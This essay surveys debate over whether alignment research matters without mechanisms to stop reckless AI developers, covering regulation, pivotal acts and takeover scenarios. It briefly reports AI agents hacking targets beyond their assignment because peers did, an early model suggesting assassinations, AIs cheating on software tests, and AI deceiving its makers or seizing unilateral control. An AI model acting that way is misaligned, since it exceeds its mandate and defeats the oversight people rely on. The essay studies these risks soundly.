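# Whether AI safety requires a way to stop reckless developers, and what alignment research is worth without one

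## The difference between a safe AI and a world without dangerous AI

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Research on how to do this is called technical alignment. It includes training methods, tests, and tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and the leading AI companies all do some. The results only help with systems whose builders use them, so a company, government or private group that ignores them can still build something dangerous. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe conclude that something has to stop reckless builders, and a few go further and argue that alignment research may matter little until there is a way to do so. Others expect aligned AI itself to protect against dangerous systems, or think that trying to stop builders would do more harm than good.

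The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Such a system might escape its makers' control, or it might obey makers who use it to do something terrible.

### Alignment describes one system at a time

Definitions of alignment differ mainly over whose wishes count. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and leave open which humans. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define it in terms of what the developer wants, and give an example that shows why the choice matters. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful to users as possible, and only then to be harmless. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical tried the early version, it suggested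 assassinating leaders of the field and gave names and reasons. The model did what its user asked, but not what OpenAI wanted from a finished product.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an aligned AI narrowly, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good.

One case of misalignment occurred in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked targets unrelated to their assignment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's note that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the agent should continue because its peers were doing it.

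All these definitions describe a system, or at most a group of systems under one developer, but safety from catastrophe depends on every sufficiently powerful system that anyone builds. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful person who solves the extremely hard problem of making an AI that will never hurt anyone, or build another AI that would. A sloppier person sees how impressive it is, builds another and gets the safety part wrong. Everyone dies, even though the careful person's AI was safe.

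If n developers each build a powerful system, and each system independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten developers and a 10% risk each, that is about 65%. If nine of them use a perfect alignment method, the figure falls to 10%, all of it from the tenth developer. If the tenth is unusually careless and its system has a 50% risk, the total risk is at least 50%, however safe the other nine are. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the nine aligned systems do nothing to stop the tenth. Much of the disagreement is about whether that assumption holds.

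Großmann stresses that even if every system were aligned, the whole might not be safe, because harm can also come from interactions among many systems, people and institutions.

### Who the reckless actor might be

A reckless actor is a developer, state or group that would build a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. The phrase covers respectable companies as well as the villains it suggests, and the two would often have to be stopped in different ways.

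A malicious actor wants to cause harm, or wants power and accepts the harm. Publishing better safety methods does nothing to restrain this person, and a more obedient AI is a better weapon. Denying access might work, and Guest and colleagues suggest keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. Open release matters because a malicious actor may not need to develop a model. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

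A careless developer doesn't want to hurt anyone but skips safety steps. Cheap, well-documented safety tools could fix much of this, and so could an inspector.

Overconfidence is harder to deal with, because an overconfident developer has done some safety work and believes in it. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment efforts can produce a false sense of security, and they recommend outside auditors. Threats of punishment do little to deter a developer who expects nothing to go wrong.

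Other developers see the danger and would rather go slower, but have rivals. Aligning a system may take extra money or time, or reduce its performance. This burden is known as the alignment tax, and developers who avoid it get ahead. If everyone reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep cutting precautions to gain an advantage. An AI company may also collect much of the profit from its systems while bearing only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, which further weakens its incentive to be careful. These pressures apply especially to frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. A rule that binds their rivals at the same time could change their behaviour where urging them to be careful would not.

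Real organisations can of course be several of these at once.

### Prevention, punishment and resilience

A prevention mechanism is any arrangement able to stop an actor from building or running a dangerous AI system before harm occurs. The proposals take five main forms:

- Domestic licensing: a national regulator can refuse permission to train or release a model that poses more risk than society will accept.
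- A treaty: states agree not to build certain systems, and rely on verification (inspection, monitoring or technical checks) to find out whether the others are complying.
- Control of chips: governments restrict who can obtain or use large amounts of compute, the chips and processing that AI needs for training and running.
- Deterrence by threat: a state lets its rivals know that it will sabotage, sanction or attack any project that comes too close to a dangerous system.
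- An AI that polices others: a powerful aligned system watches for dangerous projects and blocks them, or ends the danger in a single stroke, a so-called pivotal act.

These can overlap. A treaty might work mainly through controls on chips, for example, since AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium and compute is the closest analogue, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Compute is also measurable, and the compute used in a training run is usually given as its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes a "Halt", which is a global moratorium on frontier AI, from an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world impose a Halt on demand. A country can favour building an Off Switch without wanting a Halt yet.

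If a policing AI were strong enough, it would make itself or its owners a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order that could prevent any challenge to itself.

Two other responses to danger are easy to confuse with prevention, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps to keep them apart. Imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of some glass, some metal and a battery. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default, and argues that stabilising such a world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist today. Prevention here means stopping people from assembling the bomb. Punishment means jailing the bomber afterwards, when the city is already gone. (Punishment can discourage people in advance, but only those who expect to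 be around for it and care. Deterrence by threat counts as prevention because the threat is against the building of the system, and the state making it can act before the system does any damage.)

Resilience means arranging society so that it can withstand the explosion and recover. dynomight works through the example of a nuclear bomb. The most powerful warhead in the US stockpile does heavy damage within about 3 km. If Americans were spread evenly across the continental United States, at 42.9 people per square kilometre, a circle of that size would hold about 1,213 of them. Losing them would be terrible, but civilisation would survive. Spreading people out this way would mean giving up cities.

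The measures proposed for AI are less drastic. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) propose rewards for people who report software flaws, better defences for hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening blocks an attack before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't restrict AI developers, so it counts as a resilience measure. How much such measures can achieve depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to cause harm with a technology to those needed to prevent that harm.

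### Three readings of "alignment work may not matter"

The claim that alignment research matters little without prevention can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

On the no-effect reading, alignment work does not reduce catastrophic risk unless something stops developers from building AI recklessly. If someone will eventually build an unaligned superintelligence, and nothing can stop it once it exists, then the number of well-behaved systems already running does not affect the outcome. This is a very strong claim, because a single realistic way for an aligned system to block or survive a dangerous one would refute it.

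On the milder adoption reading, alignment work reduces risk only as far as developers use it, so past some point a better method helps less than getting more developers to use an existing one. Casper and colleagues take a similar view. They write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They describe protection against AI-generated sexual abuse images as an area where the science is comparatively mature and adoption lags. How much this limits the value of research depends on how readily safety methods spread. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is optimistic about this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that rivals can adopt published safety techniques and that competition for staff and customers pushes them to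 match responsible practices.

On the backfire reading, alignment work can make matters worse. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. Alignment makes AI more useful, which can bring in money and speed up dangerous capabilities faster than safeguards. It can lull people into thinking the problem is under control. It can give a malicious owner a more dependable tool. Finally, it can make a system safe enough for a developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for society, which they call the dangerous valley. In a made-up example, releasing a system is worth 100 to its developer and 200 to society as a whole, while an accident would mean a loss of 500 for the developer and 10,000 for society. The developer gains from release whenever the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. If alignment research cuts that chance from 30%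 to 5%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and society takes on an expected loss of 500 for a benefit of 200.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because malicious owners can only carry out a plan with an AI that does what they tell it. A person can accept that alignment research sometimes backfires without wanting it to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could avoid this problem in principle, and Guest and colleagues still call alignment efforts extremely valuable.

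### Necessary, sufficient and most urgent

Prevention is necessary if lasting safety is impossible without it, and sufficient if it would be enough even if nobody ever solved alignment. A perfect and permanent ban would be sufficient, at least for avoiding AI catastrophe, because nobody would build a system that could cause one. A licensing regime that lets careful companies proceed would not be, because their systems would still have to be safe.

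A problem is more urgent if the next year of work or the next million dollars would do more good there. That depends on how much time is left, how tractable each problem is and who is already working on it. A new hospital needs both surgeons and electricity, but which should get this month's money depends on what the hospital already has.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than 20 years, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. It therefore treats prevention as the urgent task and alignment as a condition for ever resuming development. Großmann holds that alignment is insufficient and should complement political and institutional measures, but this does not by itself imply a ban. Someone can also consider prevention urgent but not necessary. For example, they might expect aligned AI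 to protect the world eventually and still want chip controls today to get through the years before then.

### The four positions

Proponents of prevention, including MIRI (2026), argue that if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, so the world needs a way to stop everyone. Others put their hopes in aligned AI, and think the first trustworthy powerful systems could hold off or outcompete later dangerous ones without a ban. A third camp wants rules that give alignment research more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the best-known recent statement of this view, calls for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing capability growth without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Opponents of prevention, including Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle and costly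 strategy, and that governments should work on resilience instead.

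## The case that prevention is necessary

The world is safe only if nobody, ever, can build an unaligned powerful AI, according to Otto Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. Aligning a single system does not achieve that. Barten works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and others have since made much the same case. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

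1. Several actors will become able to build AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe.
2. At least one of these actors will be reckless.
3. A single failure can be irreversible.
4. Safe systems do not by themselves stop unsafe ones.
5. Therefore something has to stop the reckless builders.

Under premise 3, a failure can be irreversible but need not be, and a reckless builder might get lucky. The premises therefore imply that humanity runs a serious risk until something stops the reckless builders, but not that disaster is certain. Any prevention mechanism could fill this role, not only a law.

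### Several builders, some of them reckless

Premise 1 would be false if nobody ever built such a system, or if only one actor did. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "technical plateau" for a future in which the science turns out to be too hard. They doubt that a plateau will save humanity. AI systems that can do AI research might speed up their own improvement. Even without superintelligence, millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Sceptics point to obstacles such as a shortage of human-written training data, but Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, over which an obstacle lasting a few decades makes little difference.

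A single developer seems unlikely to get far enough ahead to shut everyone else out while the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The number of capable developers may also grow. Today's most advanced AI depends on chips from very few companies and on data centres that use as much power as a small city. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti warned in the magazine Persuasion that better algorithms and hardware could change this within a few years, and eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists and other small groups. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

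Premise 2 would be plausible even if every developer meant well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose N developers are each deciding whether to go ahead with a project, and each wants to do so only if the project is good for the world. Its true value, V*, is negative, but nobody knows that. Each developer's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. Then the probability that a particular developer mistakes the bad project for a good one is

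p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the probability that at least one of the N developers does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, then each developer has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in larger groups. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

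One of their historical examples comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He at first vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

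As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, by enough to cancel out the bias. They calculate how much reluctance is needed, using a version of the model where the project's true value is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two developers do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of that value exceeds 0.54. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1. An overconfident developer is unlikely to raise its threshold like this voluntarily. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also recommends deferring to laws and customs that discourage acting alone, and building institutions that make such situations rarer. An AI regulator with the power to refuse a licence would be one such institution.

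The model leaves out several things that affect whether a developer goes ahead. AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes it less likely that one of them goes ahead when the others would not. But they also want money and prestige, which makes going ahead more likely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the theory, which Bostrom and his co-authors concede. This is a fair point about most inventions, but a mistake that ended civilisation would leave no one to record it, so history is a poor guide to irreversible mistakes.

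The curse also makes prevention harder. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, one state that underestimates the treaty's value can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A worldwide AI agreement that required unanimous consent would be very vulnerable to this problem.

### Whether one failure is final

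Alex Amadori's *The Three Filters* (2026) argues for a strong version of premise 3, in which a large enough lead in AI would let its owner, or the AI itself, take over every country in the world using few resources and at little risk. The winner would be a singleton that no one could ever remove. Amadori works at ControlAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

One reader replied that a large lead is not enough. The best American models were already well ahead of the best open-weight ones, but keeping that gap would not let the United States easily take over China. The reader guessed that a takeover would need at least a year's lead, a way to cripple rivals without their noticing, and an expensive force of drones and robots.

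Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, doubts that extremely powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc argues that countries also have conflicting goals but rarely wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic, but reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, whereas humans might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, war between countries could also cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

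If the early failures are survivable, governments could learn from them and ban the technology. Cappelen and colleagues consider this one of the more plausible routes to a ban, and cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But serious harm doesn't always lead to a ban. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and the world has not eliminated its causes. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if an AI system clearly caused it and no small fix would have prevented it. It also has to be big enough to frighten people but small enough to leave survivors who can learn from it.

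Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a broader argument that does not depend on extinction. It counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis is that the real world is vulnerable, like the imaginary one with home-made nuclear bombs, and will stay so until it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many want money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

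One of Bostrom's imaginary histories closely resembles an AI race. Before the first nuclear test, scientists at the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have decided to test the bomb anyway. If the test had ended in disaster, the cause would have been competition rather than malice or carelessness about the physics.

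Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the downsides of the policing and world governance that could stabilise a vulnerable world. (Fear of an oppressive enforcer is a large part of the case against prevention.)

### A hundred projects

Premise 4 also has a counterpart in Bostrom's paper. When a technology has a hidden danger, a cautious first developer helps only if incautious ones do not then rush in, or if something has stabilised the world in the meantime. Miotti, like dynomight, applies the point to alignment, and thinks only government intervention could stop the next developer.

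A larger version of the ten-developer example shows how much difference this could make. Imagine 100 projects, each building a system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. Ninety are careful. The other ten are reckless, and each of those has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each careful project has a probability c of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − c)^90 × 0.9^10

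The table shows the result for three values of c, and what happens if something stops all ten reckless projects but none of the careful ones.

| Chance that a careful project causes a catastrophe | Total risk with the reckless projects running | Total risk with the reckless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 9% |
| 0 (perfect alignment) | 65% | 0 |

On these assumptions, making the careful projects ten times safer while the reckless ones keep running cuts the total risk by 18 percentage points, which is a lot. But perfecting alignment after that cuts it by only about 3 more, because the ten reckless projects account for almost all of the remaining risk.

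Stopping the reckless projects isn't enough either. If the careful ones each still have a 1% chance of failure, there are so many of them that the total risk is 60%. Bringing it below 10% takes both measures, unless the rule stops all 100 projects.

The chance of catastrophe rises if the projects keep building more powerful systems. If every careful project achieves perfect alignment, but each reckless project takes the same 10% risk in each of three generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 96%.

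These calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that all ten reckless projects copied the same design, which either works for all of them or fails for all of them. Then, with perfect alignment elsewhere, the total risk is 10% instead of 65%. Real projects would be between these extremes, since they share many methods but differ in data, security and management.

Another assumption is that reckless projects stay as dangerous as they were. If they adopted enough published safety techniques to halve their failure rate to 5%, the total risk with perfect alignment elsewhere would fall from 65% to 40%. Alignment research would then help by making its least careful users safer.

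The biggest assumption is that no project ends the danger for everyone. Suppose instead that the projects finish in random order, and the first careful one to finish is perfectly aligned and can stop all the rest. Careful projects outnumber reckless ones nine to one, so a careful one usually finishes first, and the total risk is only about 1%. But the order may not be random, because skipping safety work saves time. If all ten reckless projects finish before any careful one, the risk is 65% again. In this example, then, whether alignment can protect the world depends on what an aligned system can do to the other projects and whether it arrives in time.

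### Barten's three ways out

Barten sees three possible ways to protect the world from every later builder. The most dramatic is a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the toy example of an aligned superintelligence that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. In a later version, the AI would subtly alter the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Barten points out that people could make new chips, so the AI might have to keep intervening indefinitely.

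Another way is lasting regulation, which Barten defines broadly to include anything that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any length of time. Finally, defence might prove stronger than offence, so that aligned superintelligences could protect humanity indefinitely from unaligned ones that already exist.

In 2023 Barten found that the leading labs, governments and think tanks had little interest in pivotal acts, and that most people thought a lasting advantage for defence was unrealistic, which left regulation as the remaining option. Barten argues that even if someone solved alignment, the world would still need rules to keep superintelligence away from people who would run it without safeguards. Rules strong enough to do this could also keep it away from the leading labs, and if they could keep it from everyone for as long as necessary, humanity would be safe from AI without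 ever solving alignment. Barten therefore concludes that people who want to reduce existential risk should put regulation ahead of alignment. Industry could do the alignment work, since it stands to profit from aligned AI, and should have to prove that its systems are safe.

Restraining everyone is politically much harder than restraining only outsiders, though the technical job may be the same, since a monitoring system that can find a secret data centre can easily find a famous one. Leading companies and their governments might gladly support rules that shut out reckless newcomers, then fight the same rules when they applied to themselves. If the rules do exempt a few trusted labs, those labs need alignment to deserve the trust. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, with total risk ranging from 60% down to zero depending on how well the labs align their systems.

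Even if Barten is right that the world needs one of the three, whether regulation deserves priority depends on how likely each one is to work, which Barten admits is hard to quantify. Barten also accepts that pursuing all three could be worthwhile. The preference for regulation rests on a personal bet that offence will beat defence, and that good enough global regulation is more likely than an aligned superintelligence arriving in time and carrying out a successful pivotal act. The right priority also depends on who is doing the work, since a gifted alignment researcher might be a poor lobbyist.

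The three ways can also overlap. When a reader suggested that an aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones, Barten agreed that this was realistic but answered that only a state could legally force people not to build AI. In Barten's view, the AI would then be helping to enforce regulation, and getting that regulation in place was the more important task for now. This is plausible for an AI that obeys the law, but an AI or a company willing to break the law would not have to wait for a legislature, which is one reason pivotal acts alarm people.

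### The three filters

Amadori goes further and argues that solving alignment would still leave the world on course for disaster in two other ways. Amadori reasons that if superintelligence gives its owner an unbeatable advantage, everyone who understands this has to get it first or stop others from getting it. Cutting one more corner always seems reasonable, because it helps in the race and probably won't be the one that causes the catastrophe. This goes on until even the least careful competitor is too scared to cut any more. Amadori sees no reason to expect that point to be safe, since a state has to weigh the danger of the technology against the danger of annihilation by an enemy.

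A plan for surviving superintelligence then has to pass three filters, one of which is the risk of war. A state that expects its rival to win the race expects to stop existing, so it will go beyond spying and covert sabotage. If the rival's data centres are heavily protected, the losing state may attack its rival's power grid, back a coup or invade. Amadori finds no strong mechanism to keep such a conflict from becoming nuclear.

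Misaligned AI is another filter. In a race, companies make their systems only as safe as they must be for people to use them. Programmers will put up with an AI that cheats on software tests if they can usually catch it. This kind of safety comes from fixing past failures, and it may not carry over to new work, such as putting AI systems in charge of AI research. Amadori also believes alignment research does more for capabilities than for safety.

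If a responsible team is in the lead and solves alignment, the remaining filter is rule by a singleton. Amadori expects the team's own government to take over the project before it is finished, probably as a military programme. If that government is too slow, a foreign state may steal the work, or a manipulative executive may take control of the company. Whoever ends up with the superintelligence could rule the world permanently, and Amadori would not trust any person, company or existing government with that power.

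Alignment research deals with only one of these dangers, and trying to win the race for a favoured country deals with none. Hours after the essay came out, Dario Amodei published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amadori judged that it dealt with none of them either, because the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment.

According to Amadori, only common knowledge that nobody is trying to build superintelligence removes the pressure. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Private restraint is not enough, because if China stopped but the United States suspected that it had not, the United States would still have a reason to race or attack. China, knowing this, would have a reason to start again. With reliable mutual monitoring, neither country would need to race or attack. If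 countries later wanted to build superintelligence, they could do so slowly and under one another's supervision, which would give alignment research a much better chance of succeeding.

A reader objected that a ban faces the same competitive pressure as the plans it is meant to replace, and may be even more fragile, because it fails if a single secret project succeeds anywhere. The winners would also be people willing to break international law, whom few would choose for that position.

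Amadori answered that governments that understood the stakes would treat a secret project almost as a declaration of war, and would do whatever it took to make sure there were none. The danger would come from inadequate monitoring that everyone trusted. Amadori also conceded that a ban would not work forever. Secret projects would become harder to rule out as more countries and groups became capable of building superintelligence, but that problem was decades away, and humanity would have that time to work out what to do.

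If a ban will eventually fail, as Amadori concedes, somebody has to use the extra decades to find a way of living with superintelligence, and alignment research is an obvious candidate. Amadori's argument gives a strong reason to put prevention first, but little reason to think that prevention could replace alignment.

The argument also assumes that states are single-minded, see the danger early and act without hesitation. Another reader complained that this leaves out the friction, uncertainty and caution of real policymaking. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after the Second World War and did not go to war with the Soviet Union to keep it. Amadori could reply that a rival's superintelligence would be a much greater threat than a rival's first atomic bomb. The prediction of "all-out war" still seems too confident, but the risk is serious enough to count against any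 plan that depends on winning a race.

### Bans, alignment and oversight as layers

The main logical objection to calling prevention necessary comes from a different way of dividing up the future. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each of which would be enough to save humanity from AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
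- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but disaster happens only if a threat gets through all four. They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each slice fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each slice has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%.

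One of their imaginary forecasters, an "alignment fan", gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. It would rise to 27% if a ban were impossible, and to 43% if alignment were impossible. This forecaster would consider a ban useful but not necessary, and would have good reason to worry more about alignment.

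The layers and the hundred projects lead to opposite conclusions about whether prevention makes alignment worth more or less. In the alignment fan's forecast, the alignment layer lowers the risk by 21.6 percentage points when a ban has a 20% chance, and by 27 points when a ban is impossible, because alignment is worth more if nothing else is going to save humanity. Among the hundred projects, alignment is worth more if prevention works. Perfect alignment in the careful projects lowers the risk by 21 points while the reckless ones are running, and by 60 points once something has stopped them.

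The difference comes from what "alignment" means in each case. The alignment layer holds only if every extremely powerful system has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Among the hundred projects, alignment is a method that ninety developers use and ten do not. If those ten never use it, the chance that no system causes a catastrophe is at most 35%. So a method that works perfectly wherever people use it can still be a poor layer. A forecaster who gives the alignment layer a 50% chance of holding has to include the chance that reckless developers adopt the method or never build an extremely powerful system.

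Cappelen and colleagues also argue that harmless AIs would not end AI development. Suppose a lab built very intelligent AIs that had no interest in humans and simply left Earth. Nobody would be hurt, but the labs would make no money, so they would go back to building systems they could exploit. Oversight has the same weakness, because developers who feel safe have every reason to build something more powerful. Even small risks add up over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive.

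A ban would be hard to achieve and to sustain. It would have to last for something like a thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues note that no accident has changed technology policy for anywhere near that long. Most people do not yet agree that AI could destroy humanity. Those who do may still want its benefits, and no developer gains much by stopping while its rivals carry on.

The layers can also weaken each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so there is no public demand for a ban. Ten years later, a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, a ban might have saved everyone else. They recommend putting more effort into turning any accident or near miss into a ban on dangerous research. They don't conclude that anyone should cause accidents or that safety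 researchers should stop preventing them.

Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, the order matters, and protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they protect against. A temporary ban on more powerful AI could give alignment researchers time to make progress before it is built. But Bostrom warns that good timing is not a lasting solution where protection remains much harder than destruction.

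Alignment that only some developers use could work as a layer in one case. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that the four stories leave out a world with many superhuman AIs, in which aligned ones keep misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story, and they support it with a simple model. If there is only one superintelligence and it has, say, a 50% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, and the aligned half bargains with the other half instead of fighting, humanity survives and ends up with about half of the world's resources. Most people would much prefer being sure of half the resources to having a 50% chance of getting them all.

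This story would make premise 4 false, because safe systems would stop unsafe ones without a ban or a pivotal act. But Cappelen and colleagues list several ways it could fail. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned AIs might find it fairly easy to destroy humanity even if aligned ones defended it. And if alignment makes a system less capable, the aligned AIs would be weaker than the misaligned ones.

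## The case that aligned AI can protect the world without a ban

People who put alignment first mostly accept that several actors will be able to build dangerous AI, and that one failure could be final. They disagree with Barten and Miotti about the other two premises. Some think that safe systems can stop unsafe ones, because whoever gets an aligned AI first could use it to shut the others down, or could stay ahead of them. Others expect alignment research to reduce the number of reckless builders, either because safe methods become the cheapest or because careful companies set an example that the rest have to follow. An objection to one of these routes often doesn't apply to the others.

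### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's (2022) argument for a pivotal act starts from a time limit. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he estimates that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), five others will be able to do the same. He expects weaker and weaker groups to follow as chips and algorithms improve. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere on Earth.

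A harmless AI isn't enough to protect the world. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. So while few others have AGI, the first aligned system has to take one very large action that keeps anyone from building an unaligned one. Melting the GPUs is a stand-in for that action. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend it, and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power the real action would take. He wouldn't count bombing every chip factory as such an action, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or improve their algorithms until the old chips were good enough.

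He also argues that no weak AI could do the job. If people could already stop every rival, they wouldn't need to wait for AI, and an AI that can do what they can't is powerful enough to be dangerous. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which needs active design features to keep it from melting down. His standard for success is low enough that he would accept a system that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

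Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this plan because he thinks researchers are not on course to align such a system, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt instead. But someone more optimistic about alignment can accept his reasoning and conclude that one well-aligned system could end the danger from everyone else by completing one very large task. This is the case in which the total risk from the hundred projects fell to about 1%.

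In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group builds it safely and the other projects carry on, one of them probably will cause it. But Critch doesn't think it follows that the first group should destroy its rivals' hardware. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

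Much of the critique is about how a company's plan to hack its competitors, or wreck their machines with tiny robots, can raise the risk even if nobody carries it out. The company has to hire people who can tolerate being against the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own people will start to distrust each other as staff come and go. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can shut the company down. Staff who leave will tell rival companies about the plan, giving them reason to fear for their own safety and race harder. Carrying out the plan is also risky, because the AI might be deceiving its makers.

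Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he thinks AI developers shouldn't be the ones who plan to build these tools. A follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends that many people and institutions share the work of protecting the world through many separate acts, which takes more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

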